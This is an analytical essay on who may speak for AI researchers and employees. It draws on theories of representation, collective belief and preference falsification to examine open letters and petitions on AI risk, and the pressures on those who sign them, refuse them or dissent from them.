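Many people speak for groups that never appointed them. The political theorist Michael Saward calls this making a representative claim, in a 2006 paper and a 2010 book, both titled *The Representative Claim*. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who has said that he represents many people in Africa who never asked him to. Saward distinguishes the people themselves from the picture of them that a speaker gives an audience. Someone who tells a parliamentary committee that "AI researchers are frightened" is giving such a picture, and the committee may accept it even if no AI researcher has heard it. Saward thinks such claims can be legitimate, since an unelected speaker may draw attention to people whom elected ones ignore. In his view, their legitimacy depends largely on whether the people being spoken for would accept them if they had a fair chance to judge.

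Lackey's and Saward's accounts together suggest three questions to ask about anyone who speaks for others.

| | Company press officer | Elected president of a learned society | Someone who speaks for "AI researchers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the speaker? | The company's managers | The members, by voting | Nobody |
| Who can object? | Managers, and employees at some risk | Any member | Any researcher who hears of the claim |
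| Who can withdraw the authority? | The managers | The members, at the next election | Nobody, because nobody gave it |

A speaker in the last column can still be right about what researchers think, but her saying "we" gives her audience no reason to believe her. She needs other evidence, such as a survey, and would do better to cite it than to speak as a representative.

### Employees and their companies

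The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a coordinated claim in Lackey's sense. Each authorised the use of their own name, and together they made one request. The group that made it consists only of the signatories. The organisers respected this limit when they called the text a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, a number they updated as more people signed. The CNN headline on Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, omits the number, and many readers will have taken it to be about employees in general. By Andrew Trask's rough count, which thezvi reprinted, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the rest may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the form.

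The notice about personal capacity on the *Pacing the Frontier* site mentions the comments but not the signatures. This omission hardly matters for a junior engineer, because no reader supposes that she sets company policy, but it matters more for the senior people listed first, since some of them help set it. Readers could learn the companies' own positions only from the companies, and by the end of launch day those positions differed considerably.

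| Company | A senior signatory | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Supported the petition |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Hoped to help develop tools for pacing, without mentioning the petition in its post |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | Did not immediately respond to CNN |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Declined to comment to CNN |

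Anthropic's spokespeople went slightly further than the employees. The signatories asked for tools to "deliberately pace" development and didn't use the word "slow" in their request. Anthropic told Gold that it was glad to see agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". After a statement like this, a legislator can ask Anthropic why it opposes a bill that would create the tools, but she couldn't fairly ask an Anthropic engineer who had signed, because the engineer doesn't control the company's lobbying.

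OpenAI committed itself to less, since its post did not mention the petition. But as Sam Altman said the next day, the company had helped shape the wording of the text that its employees published as their own.

The petition was still not a company statement, since each employee could refuse to sign and OpenAI could not sign for them. But the OpenAI employees who signed were not defying their management, and some may have known that the company was comfortable with the wording. Whether anyone felt pressured to sign, or not to, is a separate question about the consequences of signing.

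### Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive

Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his full title. He commented that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and that the leading companies were very close to systems that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Two other senior people at Meta also signed: Dawn Song and Summer Yue, the company's director of alignment and risk.

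On the same day, 28 July, the Wall Street Journal published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* by Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg (2026) found it surprising that the discourse from many AI developers "is so filled with doom". He argued that the main danger was concentration of power, so he wanted superintelligence to be widely available. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he said, that person would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He told the New York Times that week that the debate needed voices "bringing realism", as quoted in The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026).

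Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the petition and that Zuckerberg "disagreed". That overstates his article. He did not mention the petition, and he was probably not replying to it, since the two appeared on the same day. He also accepted that many risks "require serious attention" and wanted more coordination between governments and other institutions on biological risks. Someone could agree with all of his article and still want the US government to develop tools for a possible slowdown, though they would probably worry about who controlled those tools.

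His disagreement became clearer on 10 August, when he published a longer essay on Meta's website. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports his warning that slowing American AI development unnecessarily could weaken the country's lead over rivals such as China. He also wanted governments and developers to cooperate on protecting critical infrastructure without delaying new models.

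In mid-September, after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg contradicted a central premise of the petition, that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. He wrote on X that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training required, and the ability to act on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press report. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months without asking others to do the same. Delaying one product does not refute Zhao and the other signatories, because they were concerned with automated AI research, where they thought the pressure to continue would be strongest.

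Zuckerberg's statements are a better guide to Meta's policy than Zhao's signature, because Zuckerberg has the authority to set that policy. Neither the signature nor Meta's silence on launch day shows whether Meta supports the request. But Lackey's condition about subjects is useful here, because the signatories also made a technical claim, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Zhao is in a good position to know what Meta's researchers believe about that. His single signature is therefore fairly good evidence for the technical claim but poor evidence of Meta's policy.

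### Whether a chief executive can sign only for himself

A junior employee can sign for herself because the company can say that she doesn't speak for it, but it can't easily say this about the person who runs it. If Amodei had signed with a note that he was acting in a personal capacity, and an official had then asked Anthropic for its position, the answer would have come from people who report to him.

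Whether readers think a signer speaks for his company also depends on the subject. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and nobody took this as SpaceX's policy on language models. Amodei signed a text about the speed of AI research, which is his company's business and the subject on which he most often speaks for it. Even with a note that he was signing in a personal capacity, readers would have had to guess which role he was in.

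There is still a good reason to let chief executives try. A chief executive answers to a board and investors and has to watch competitors. He may sincerely want every company to slow down and yet keep his own going at full speed, because slowing down alone would only let a competitor get ahead. The public is better off knowing both his opinion and his company's conduct. If people treated every signature as a corporate commitment, he would say nothing until his board agreed.

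How far he can separate the two depends on what is being requested. A request to government is the easiest to sign as an individual, because his company cannot deliver what he is asking for. If the request is for AI companies to stop training large models, he has the power to carry it out at one of them, so readers may reasonably ask whether he will. Saying that he signed only as a private citizen would not answer them, since he holds the same beliefs at work. He would have to say whether his company will stop and, if not, why not.

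Few readers could have told from Zuckerberg's pronouns when he was speaking for himself and when he was speaking for Meta. In the Wall Street Journal he wrote "I propose a philosophy based on individual empowerment". In *The Future is for Everyone*, the August essay on Meta's site, the same sentence begins "We propose". His answer to those who want a small set of experts to decide what is best for humanity also changed, from "I disagree" to "We disagree". But he had already used "we believe" several times in the newspaper, where he also announced what Meta was "committed to", and in the essay he kept "I" for his surprise at other developers and for stories about his daughter.

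Chief executives differ in whether anyone can withdraw their authority. A board can normally dismiss one who commits the company to something the board rejects, which gives some meaning to the distinction between the person and the office. At Meta, Zuckerberg is also chairman and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. Nobody can take away his authority without his consent, so his public opinions on AI are Meta's position for most practical purposes, whether he says "I" or "we".

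Anthropic removed the difficulty in Amodei's case by endorsing the petition and citing his signature. An executive whose company has not taken a position could replace "personal capacity" with a more exact disclaimer, for example that the board has not discussed the petition's request, that he will recommend it, and that the company's plans have not changed.

### Two letters from professional bodies

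Professional societies have members, elections and officers, so they seem better placed than a company to speak for experts. Two of them were behind open letters on AI in 2023, but neither letter fully answers the three questions.

In early April, two weeks after the date of the pause letter, 19 current and past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, published *Working together on our future with AI*. They described the benefits they expected, listed concerns such as errors, bias, threats to privacy and new tools for bad actors, and called for collaboration among everyone with a stake in AI, but they did not ask for a pause. Eric Horvitz, who was also Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed as a past president of AAAI, and nothing in the letter committed Microsoft.

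AAAI's members had elected every signatory to lead the society, but few members can have been voting for a position on the dangers of AI. Those who disliked the letter could object and vote for a different kind of president next time. They could not vote out the past presidents, who keep that title for life. The letter is best read as the opinion of 19 distinguished researchers who knew the society well. The signatories presented it that way, signing by name and office without claiming that the members had approved the text.

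The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, organised its letter in July, and more than 1,300 people signed it. They stated that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a transformative force for good if people got the critical decisions right. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. Rashik Parmar, the society's chief executive, said the letter showed that the UK technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

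Parmar was entitled to speak for the society, and the 1,300 signatories for themselves, but the "UK tech community" had appointed neither to speak for it. His remark was therefore a representative claim in Saward's sense. The society had about 70,000 members at the time. Even if every signatory belonged to it, fewer than 2% of the members had signed, and well over a million people work in technology in Britain. Most people don't sign open letters about anything, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest were worried about extinction. But their opinion is unknown, so the letter didn't show what Parmar said it did.

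How much the society's name adds to a sentence in the BCS letter also depends on the sentence's topic. A chartered body for computing professionals exists partly to set standards of competence and conduct, so it has clear authority to say that people who build AI systems should follow a professional code. But computing professionals disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, and their society has no procedure for settling the question. Its leaders could have better justified the letter if they had asked for the code of conduct in the society's name and left the sentence about existential threats to the individuals who believed it.

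The AAAI presidents were more cautious, making weaker claims and not saying what anyone else thought. Their statement was also less informative, because a legislator could have guessed beforehand that leading AI researchers favoured responsible development and collaboration.

### Researchers whose work the pause letter cited

A statement can also cite people as support without their having seen it. The pause letter begins by claiming that "extensive research" has shown profound risks to humanity from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". A note to that sentence lists 12 works. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four of the researchers whose work was cited objected within days.

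Three of the four, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter had treated many questionable ideas as given and had promoted priorities that suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Bender pointed out that their paper was about language models, not hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued in her own paper that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She said AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

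In response, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said it did not mean that they endorsed the letter or that the Institute endorsed everything they thought. Scholars do cite work in this way, and if authors had to approve every citation, they could stop their critics from quoting them. Dan Hendrycks, whose work was also on the list, stood by the letter.

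Tegmark's standard is reasonable, but the letter doesn't clearly meet it. Dori-Hacohen's paper supports the claim that AI can pose profound risks, and if today's systems are dangerous, more capable ones presumably are too. She would still not choose to attribute the risk to human-competitive intelligence, because her point was that AI poses the risk before reaching that level. Bender and her co-authors had warned against mistaking fluent text for understanding, so they had even less reason to accept the phrase. If the drafters had written that "AI systems can pose profound risks", all four could probably have accepted it, whatever they thought of the pause.

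An open letter also reaches different readers than a journal does. A researcher who sees 12 works cited in a note knows that their authors may disagree with one another and with the person citing them. A newspaper reader who reads that a warning rests on "extensive research" is likely to assume that the researchers share it. The cited authors can object, as these four did, but only after publication, and they can't withdraw their signatures because they never signed. The Institute could have reduced the problem by saying what each work had found, or by sending the sentence to the authors beforehand.

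The dispute also shows why nobody could have spoken for "AI experts" as a whole in 2023. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes two fields with overlapping subjects. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as bias and misinformation, while people in AI safety mostly study the danger that very capable systems will escape human control. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström adds that this is exaggerated but not entirely false.

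The main complaint from people in AI ethics was that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and it became much more common after the two open letters of spring 2023. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, thinks nobody has shown this. A preliminary study found that AI ethics received more attention and resources in the rest of 2023. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on present harms. He admits that neither result is conclusive. Even if he is right, Bender and Dori-Hacohen could gain attention from the letter and still object to being cited in it as support for a claim they had not made.

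### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Tegmark proposed dividing people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes his definitions. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B say that nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable or would take away humanity's power.

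Tegmark argued that the 2023 extinction statement hid this difference because people in both camps signed it. He put Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis in Camp A. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, "conveniently separates the two groups". He personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. He wanted policymakers to notice the difference because, in his experience, most of them thought a person was simply for or against AI.

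Refusing to sign is weaker evidence of which camp someone is in than signing is. Suppose 100 researchers consider the statement, and 40 of them want to stop the race. If half of those 40 sign and nobody else does, every signer wants to stop, but so do 20 of the 80 who did not sign. Some people did decline for reasons unrelated to racing. One disliked the condition about public support, and another thought the wording too vague to become good law. Tegmark warned against equating a person's camp with their employer, and mentioned someone at a leading company who had wanted to sign but feared the professional consequences.

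Some people who answered him thought that asking readers which side they were on would create the groups he claimed to describe. Someone who had never identified with Camp A might start to defend it once critics had put her there. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggested describing plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build superintelligence later, when they can do it safely. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can work on one plan and be glad that others are working on the other. Its author, who is pessimistic about safety in a race and favours Plan 1, feared that the camps would push sincere people working on Plan 2 towards colleagues who mainly want status and have talked themselves into racing.

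Another reply was that two camps left no room for common positions in between. One person wanted governments to try hard for global coordination and researchers to prepare for its failure, and thought that a relatively responsible company should not stop on its own. This person would support much of what Camp B wants from governments and much of what Camp A wants from companies. Another thought that both camps had a valid point. This person wrote that humanity was not ready for superintelligence and should try to stop the race, but that competition made stopping extremely hard, so people needed plans that could work despite the competition.

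Tegmark's defenders answered that the single label "AI safety" was harmful. One of them wrote that it grouped people who wanted to prevent superintelligence with people who wanted to build it, although their efforts had very different results. This person also disliked polarisation, but thought it was worse to let the public believe that everyone who worried about AI had the same aim. A donor to "AI safety" may want to know whether the money will fund a campaign to stop the race or research that helps a company continue it. An official who hears that the AI safety community supports a policy should ask which part of the community does.

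Whether the aims are incompatible depends on what the person or company does. A university researcher who studies how to control AI systems can hope for a treaty and do useful work whether or not there is one. A company that trains larger models as fast as it can because it expects a treaty to fail makes the treaty harder to achieve, since its competitors will want to keep up. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* made a similar objection, that people who aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to go faster if they think they are more careful than their competitors. So the defenders have a strong case about companies and a much weaker one about individual researchers.

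Tegmark did not claim to speak for either camp, but he gave an audience a picture of other people, so Saward's distinction between the people and the picture applies. The AI safety community has no membership list or elections, so nobody could have authorised the picture or can withdraw it. The people it described could only object, and several did. Tegmark could have avoided much of the quarrel by grouping people by the request they supported, such as a prohibition now, and letting them explain their other beliefs.

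*Pacing the Frontier* later showed that Tegmark's picture of two camps was only partly accurate. He associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei's company was still training frontier models in July 2026, as one would expect of Camp A. But he had signed a request for tools to slow the whole field down, and he has since suggested that government should be able to block training runs and releases.

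## Weighing the costs of signing, refusing and dissenting

An engineer who fully agrees with a statement may still decline to sign it because she fears how others will react. Her employer could dismiss her or pass her over for promotion. Her colleagues and friends have less power over her, but they could quarrel with her, avoid her or stop trusting her. She has to judge the two risks separately, because laws and contracts limit what her employer may do, but hardly anything limits what her friends may think of her.

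### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused anyway and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the article appeared, Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

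A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and it makes their silence hard to interpret. William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. Listeners could not tell whether he had no complaint or had one that was too risky to voice. While the agreements were secret, listeners would not have thought to ask whether a contract was stopping him.

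Most companies also have confidentiality terms, which forbid revealing private information, such as the results of an unpublished test, whereas a non-disparagement agreement forbids critical opinions of the company, such as "the managers are reckless". Someone who signs a joint statement about AI in general reveals only her own view, so she seldom breaks a confidentiality agreement. She might break a non-disparagement agreement if the statement criticised her employer.

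### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The New York Post (2024) counted 13 signatories, 11 of them from OpenAI. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The signatories wrote that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation."

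They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, and not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after every other way of raising concerns had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly concern illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

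Some readers were disappointed. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then told the New York Times that it had run small tests before a joint safety board reviewed them. Platformer suggested the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements with OpenAI forbade them to say more.

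In a harsher criticism published by CASMI, a centre for research on safe AI at Northwestern University, a commentator found it "baffling" that people who knew of real dangers had written about the confidentiality agreements they had signed. But the signatories had listed the dangers near the start of the letter, including loss of control over AI systems. They had left out only the details, which the agreements covered. Even if it makes the letter dull, someone in that position has good reason to ask for looser terms first.

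### Whistleblower protections

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Because the danger need not involve a crime, the Act partly meets the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models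 and discovers a problem may not be covered.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. People who go public get protection only in limited circumstances, for example if an authority failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Legislators did not write either law with open letters in mind. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* reported no breach and sent no evidence to a regulator. An older part of California's Labor Code fits their situation better. It forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has interpreted to include promoting a cause. Asking the US government for an AI policy probably counts. An employee would still have to prove that her employer punished her for signing, which is difficult if her manager can cite a reorganisation or a mediocre performance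 review.

### Two anecdotes about retaliation

One man told Max Tegmark that he feared the professional consequences of signing the Statement on Superintelligence. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, who seems to work at OpenAI and refused to sign because of the vague wording, did not believe that signatories would suffer professionally. As evidence, they suggested asking colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. As far as the commenter knew, none of those colleagues had felt any pushback. The commenter encouraged any colleague who wanted to sign the statement to do so, and offered to discuss it with them on the company's internal chat.

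The petition is a fairly good test because OpenAI had opposed the bill, so employees who signed were contradicting their employer. But when there are few signatories, a lack of known cases is weak evidence. If 30 OpenAI employees had signed and each had a 5% chance of suffering for it, there would still be a 21% chance that nobody suffered. The commenter might also not hear about every case, because an employee who missed a promotion might not know why, or might not tell a colleague. If the commenter would have heard about only half of such cases, the chance of hearing about none would rise to 47%.

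Tegmark's anecdote is no stronger. It comes second-hand from one unnamed man, and is evidence that he was afraid, not that his company would have punished him. He may have had some reason to worry. thezvi quotes Kokotajlo's recollection of hearing people at OpenAI say "We need to sell the public on AGI", because an angry public might not let them build it. A company that thinks this way has a motive to resent employees who alarm the public, though it won't necessarily punish them.

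Another participant replied that the people who hesitated were probably thinking of future climates as well as the current one. This is a good answer, since the commenter's assurance covered only the present. A name stays on a public list when a new manager arrives or the employee applies for another job. Signatories also cannot control what the organisers do next. One person who signed the Statement on Superintelligence opened the announcement e-mail a day later and found the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", which they thought might put off undecided employees of large technology companies.

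Even when a signatory loses her job, outsiders can seldom tell why. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed by autumn 2026, is on the launch-day list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. Her dismissal is unlikely to have been retaliation for signing, because OpenAI had helped to word the statement.

### When refusing is the risk

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. With so few names missing, the employees who hadn't signed were easy to identify. People outside the company soon compared the signatures with the names on an OpenAI safety paper and found that only five of the nine coauthors still at the company had signed. An employee who had been asleep or undecided could now look disloyal.

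Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of those who did not sign. OpenAI fired him the following April, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* includes his account of the firing. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that the company needed much better security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. He replied that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. His case is poor evidence of the consequences of refusing to sign, because his missing signature may have damaged his standing, but the memo probably did too, and the alleged leak could have been enough by itself to get him fired.

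*Pacing the Frontier* put much less pressure on people who did not sign. Even at Anthropic, which supported the petition, fewer than a tenth of the staff signed in the first days, so a junior employee who did not sign was in the majority. A head of safety research who did not sign would have been more conspicuous, because journalists look for such people by name and ask about any who are missing.

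### Why colleagues feel entitled to object

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has explained why people rebuke a fellow member for contradicting their group's view, even if they privately agree with the dissenter. In *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987) and later work, she argued that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body. They do this by openly showing one another that they are ready to let the view stand as the group's. No member has to believe it personally, but each owes it to the others not to contradict it without warning, and none can cancel the commitment alone.

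In one of Gilbert's examples, a poetry discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem, and a few minutes later one member flatly states the opposite. The others may feel that she has done more than misread the poem. They can say "But we agreed!", which would make no sense if she had merely happened to share their opinion. If she begins with "Speaking personally", she signals that she is stating her own view without changing the group's, and so keeps her side of the commitment. The others may still like her less after learning that she never accepted what they thought they had settled, but they have weaker grounds for complaint.

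How far this applies to AI experts depends on how they reached their common text. The September 2026 paper on automated AI research had 22 authors, who negotiated its wording together. If one of them told a newspaper that its main recommendation was foolish, the others could fairly object that he had agreed to it. Most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made no such agreement with each other. They each sent a form to the organisers, often without knowing who else would sign. A signatory who later changes her mind may disappoint the others, but she hasn't broken a promise to them. She does owe readers a correction, because they may still be relying on her name.

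Gilbert's account also explains why it is wrong to treat a loose community as if it had adopted a position. Attending the same conferences and mostly agreeing about AI does not commit people to anything. They may be surprised when one of them disagrees, but that does not entitle them to accuse that person of disloyalty.

### Matthew Barnett and the charge of treachery

In 2025, Matthew Barnett left Epoch, which researches trends in AI, and co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up the automation of work. He still considered himself an effective altruist, someone who tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists want AI development to slow down. Barnett reported that a prominent member of the community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". People who replied identified this person as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause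 in AI development. He thought that slowing AI had become a sacred value for people who should treat it as an open question, and compared their reactions to a cult's.

Several people defended Barnett. One called the accusation unreasonable and wrote that Elmore did not speak for the movement. Another found Barnett's defence unpersuasive but asked readers not to vote his comment below zero, because it deserved a hearing. A third observed that Barnett had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years, and thought he could only have betrayed the cause if he had first claimed to support it.

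Barnett's critics said the accusation was about money. Epoch had accepted funds from people who wanted to understand AI progress in order to make it safer, and the critics suspected that he was now using what he had learned there to accelerate it. Barnett answered that he had never redirected such funds, that separate investors had paid for the start-up, Mechanize, and that it would not make meaningful use of his work at Epoch. One critic asked what "meaningful" excluded, and argued that donors would now be more reluctant to support forecasters who disagreed with them, which would harm people who had nothing to do with Mechanize. Barnett did not accept the charge, but he admitted that his talk of cults had "generated more heat than light".

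On Gilbert's account, Barnett's opinions were not treachery, because he never joined in a commitment to slow AI down. The complaint about funding would have to rest on something else, such as an understanding between Epoch and its donors, but nobody in the exchange gave the terms of one. Saying that he was "speaking personally" would not have helped Barnett much. The phrase can separate a person's opinion from the group's, but his critics objected to what the company he had started would do.

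This is one person's account of his own experience, given in the middle of an argument, but it is a reminder that not all the social pressure comes from people who want to build AI faster. A researcher whose friends favour a pause may find opposing one as hard as an OpenAI engineer finds supporting one.

### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh what they would gain from the outcome, what others will think of them, and the satisfaction of saying what they believe. One person among thousands hardly affects the outcome, so people mostly choose between protecting their reputation and saying what they believe.

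The man who spoke to Tegmark was not falsifying his preferences merely by leaving his name off the list. He would have been if he had told his colleagues that the statement was silly. His silence left them uncertain about his opinion, but calling the statement silly would have misled them and made the next secret supporter feel more alone.

Pressure can also lead people to sign. An OpenAI employee who privately thought the board had been right about Altman in 2023 might have signed the letter anyway, to avoid being one of the 70 who didn't. The list doesn't show how many people did this. The total may exaggerate support when signing is popular and understate it when signing is unpopular.

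Kuran also thought that people who hide their preferences tend to hide the reasons for them. A safety researcher who pretends to be untroubled will not mention the experiment that troubles her, because a colleague would then guess that she is worried. Everyone on her team then knows less about the risk, including those who would have disagreed with her about what to do.

### How one cautious person can stop a cascade

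If people hide their views out of fear, each new signature may make the next one easier. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his models, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

Thresholds can arise from shared risk. Suppose that signing is worth 1 unit to each of ten employees. If she signed alone, the most confident would suffer 1 unit from their employer's anger, the next 2, and so on up to 10 for the most nervous. If the anger is spread evenly over everyone who signs, an employee who would suffer k units alone suffers k / (n + 1) if she signs after n others. She is willing to sign once this is no more than 1, so once n is at least k − 1. The ten thresholds are therefore 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

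The employee with threshold 0 signs straight away. The one with threshold 1 sees her name and adds his own. With two names on the statement, the employee with threshold 2 signs too, and this continues until all ten have signed.

Now make the employee with threshold 1 slightly more nervous, so that he waits for two others.

| Thresholds of the ten employees | Who signs |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
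| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Only the first |

The first employee signs as before. The next two will each sign only after two others have, so nobody signs second. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of signatures has fallen from ten to one. A manager who sees the single name will probably conclude that the company has one unhappy employee and nine satisfied ones, although all ten want the same thing. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

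Real employees don't have such exact thresholds, and many care more about who has signed than how many. If a respected research director signs first, her signature may have as much influence as five ordinary ones. The model still gives good reason not to infer employees' opinions from a short list of signatures, and for organisers to approach a few confident people before publishing anything.

### Promises to sign if others do

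In his post, Tegmark offered employees who feared a backlash a way to sign conditionally. They could e-mail him the sentence "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", with whatever number made them comfortable.

It restores all ten signatures in the second row of the table. Each employee privately tells the organiser how many others must sign before they will, and the organiser looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. If all ten sign, each has nine co-signers, and nobody asked for more than that. The organiser can publish all ten names at once, so nobody is ever listed with only one other person. In general, a group of n people can sign together if each has a threshold of n − 1 or less.

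Conditional signatures, which count only if enough other people sign, cannot create support that doesn't exist. If the two most nervous employees in a group of ten each required twelve other signers, their condition could never be met, but the other eight, with thresholds from 0 to 7, could still sign together. If all ten employees required ten other signers, nobody would sign.

A weakness of the offer is that it gives the organiser a list of people who are afraid to appear on one, and Tegmark was asking them to write to his personal e-mail address. An employee has to trust him not to lose the list and to count the others correctly, since she can't check his count before her own name appears. An independent lawyer might be a better person to hold the promises, especially one who agreed to destroy them by a fixed date if too few arrived. Employees could also make the condition more precise,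 for example by asking for ten others, including two managers.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Anonymous signing lets people add to the number of signatories without waiting for others to join them. Employees of Google and OpenAI used it in February 2026 for an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", written during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the employees asked their own leaders to refuse as well.

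The signatories thought officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter therefore had the same purpose as the sheet of paper Ana and Ben signed in front of each other.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March. This growth is consistent with people waiting for others to sign first, but also with the news taking a few days to spread.

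About half the signatories in Engadget's count were anonymous. The organisers checked that each of them was a current employee and promised to delete the identifying details afterwards. The check keeps outsiders from padding the list, and the deletion means that hackers or courts can't later obtain the names. But once the details are gone, nobody can repeat the check. The organisers can't easily tell whether someone signed twice, and a person who changes her mind can't easily prove which entry was hers.

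### What anonymous signatories give up

The share of people who sign anonymously has varied a great deal.

| Statement | Signatories | Anonymous | Position of the employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 | 46% | Signatories criticised the companies' own rules |
| Amazon employees' letter, November 2025 | Over 1,000 | All | Signatories criticised the company's AI plans |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", early count, 2026 | Over 450 | About 50% | Signatories asked leaders to refuse a government demand |
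| *Pacing the Frontier*, launch day, July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% | Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI helped with the wording |

The Amazon letter warned chief executive Andy Jassy of "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*, Fortune). Amazon had announced about 14,000 job cuts a month earlier, so its employees had special reason to be careful. The pattern fits the idea that people hide their names when they expect their employer to object. Four letters are too few to establish this, though, and the organisers may simply have offered anonymity in different ways.

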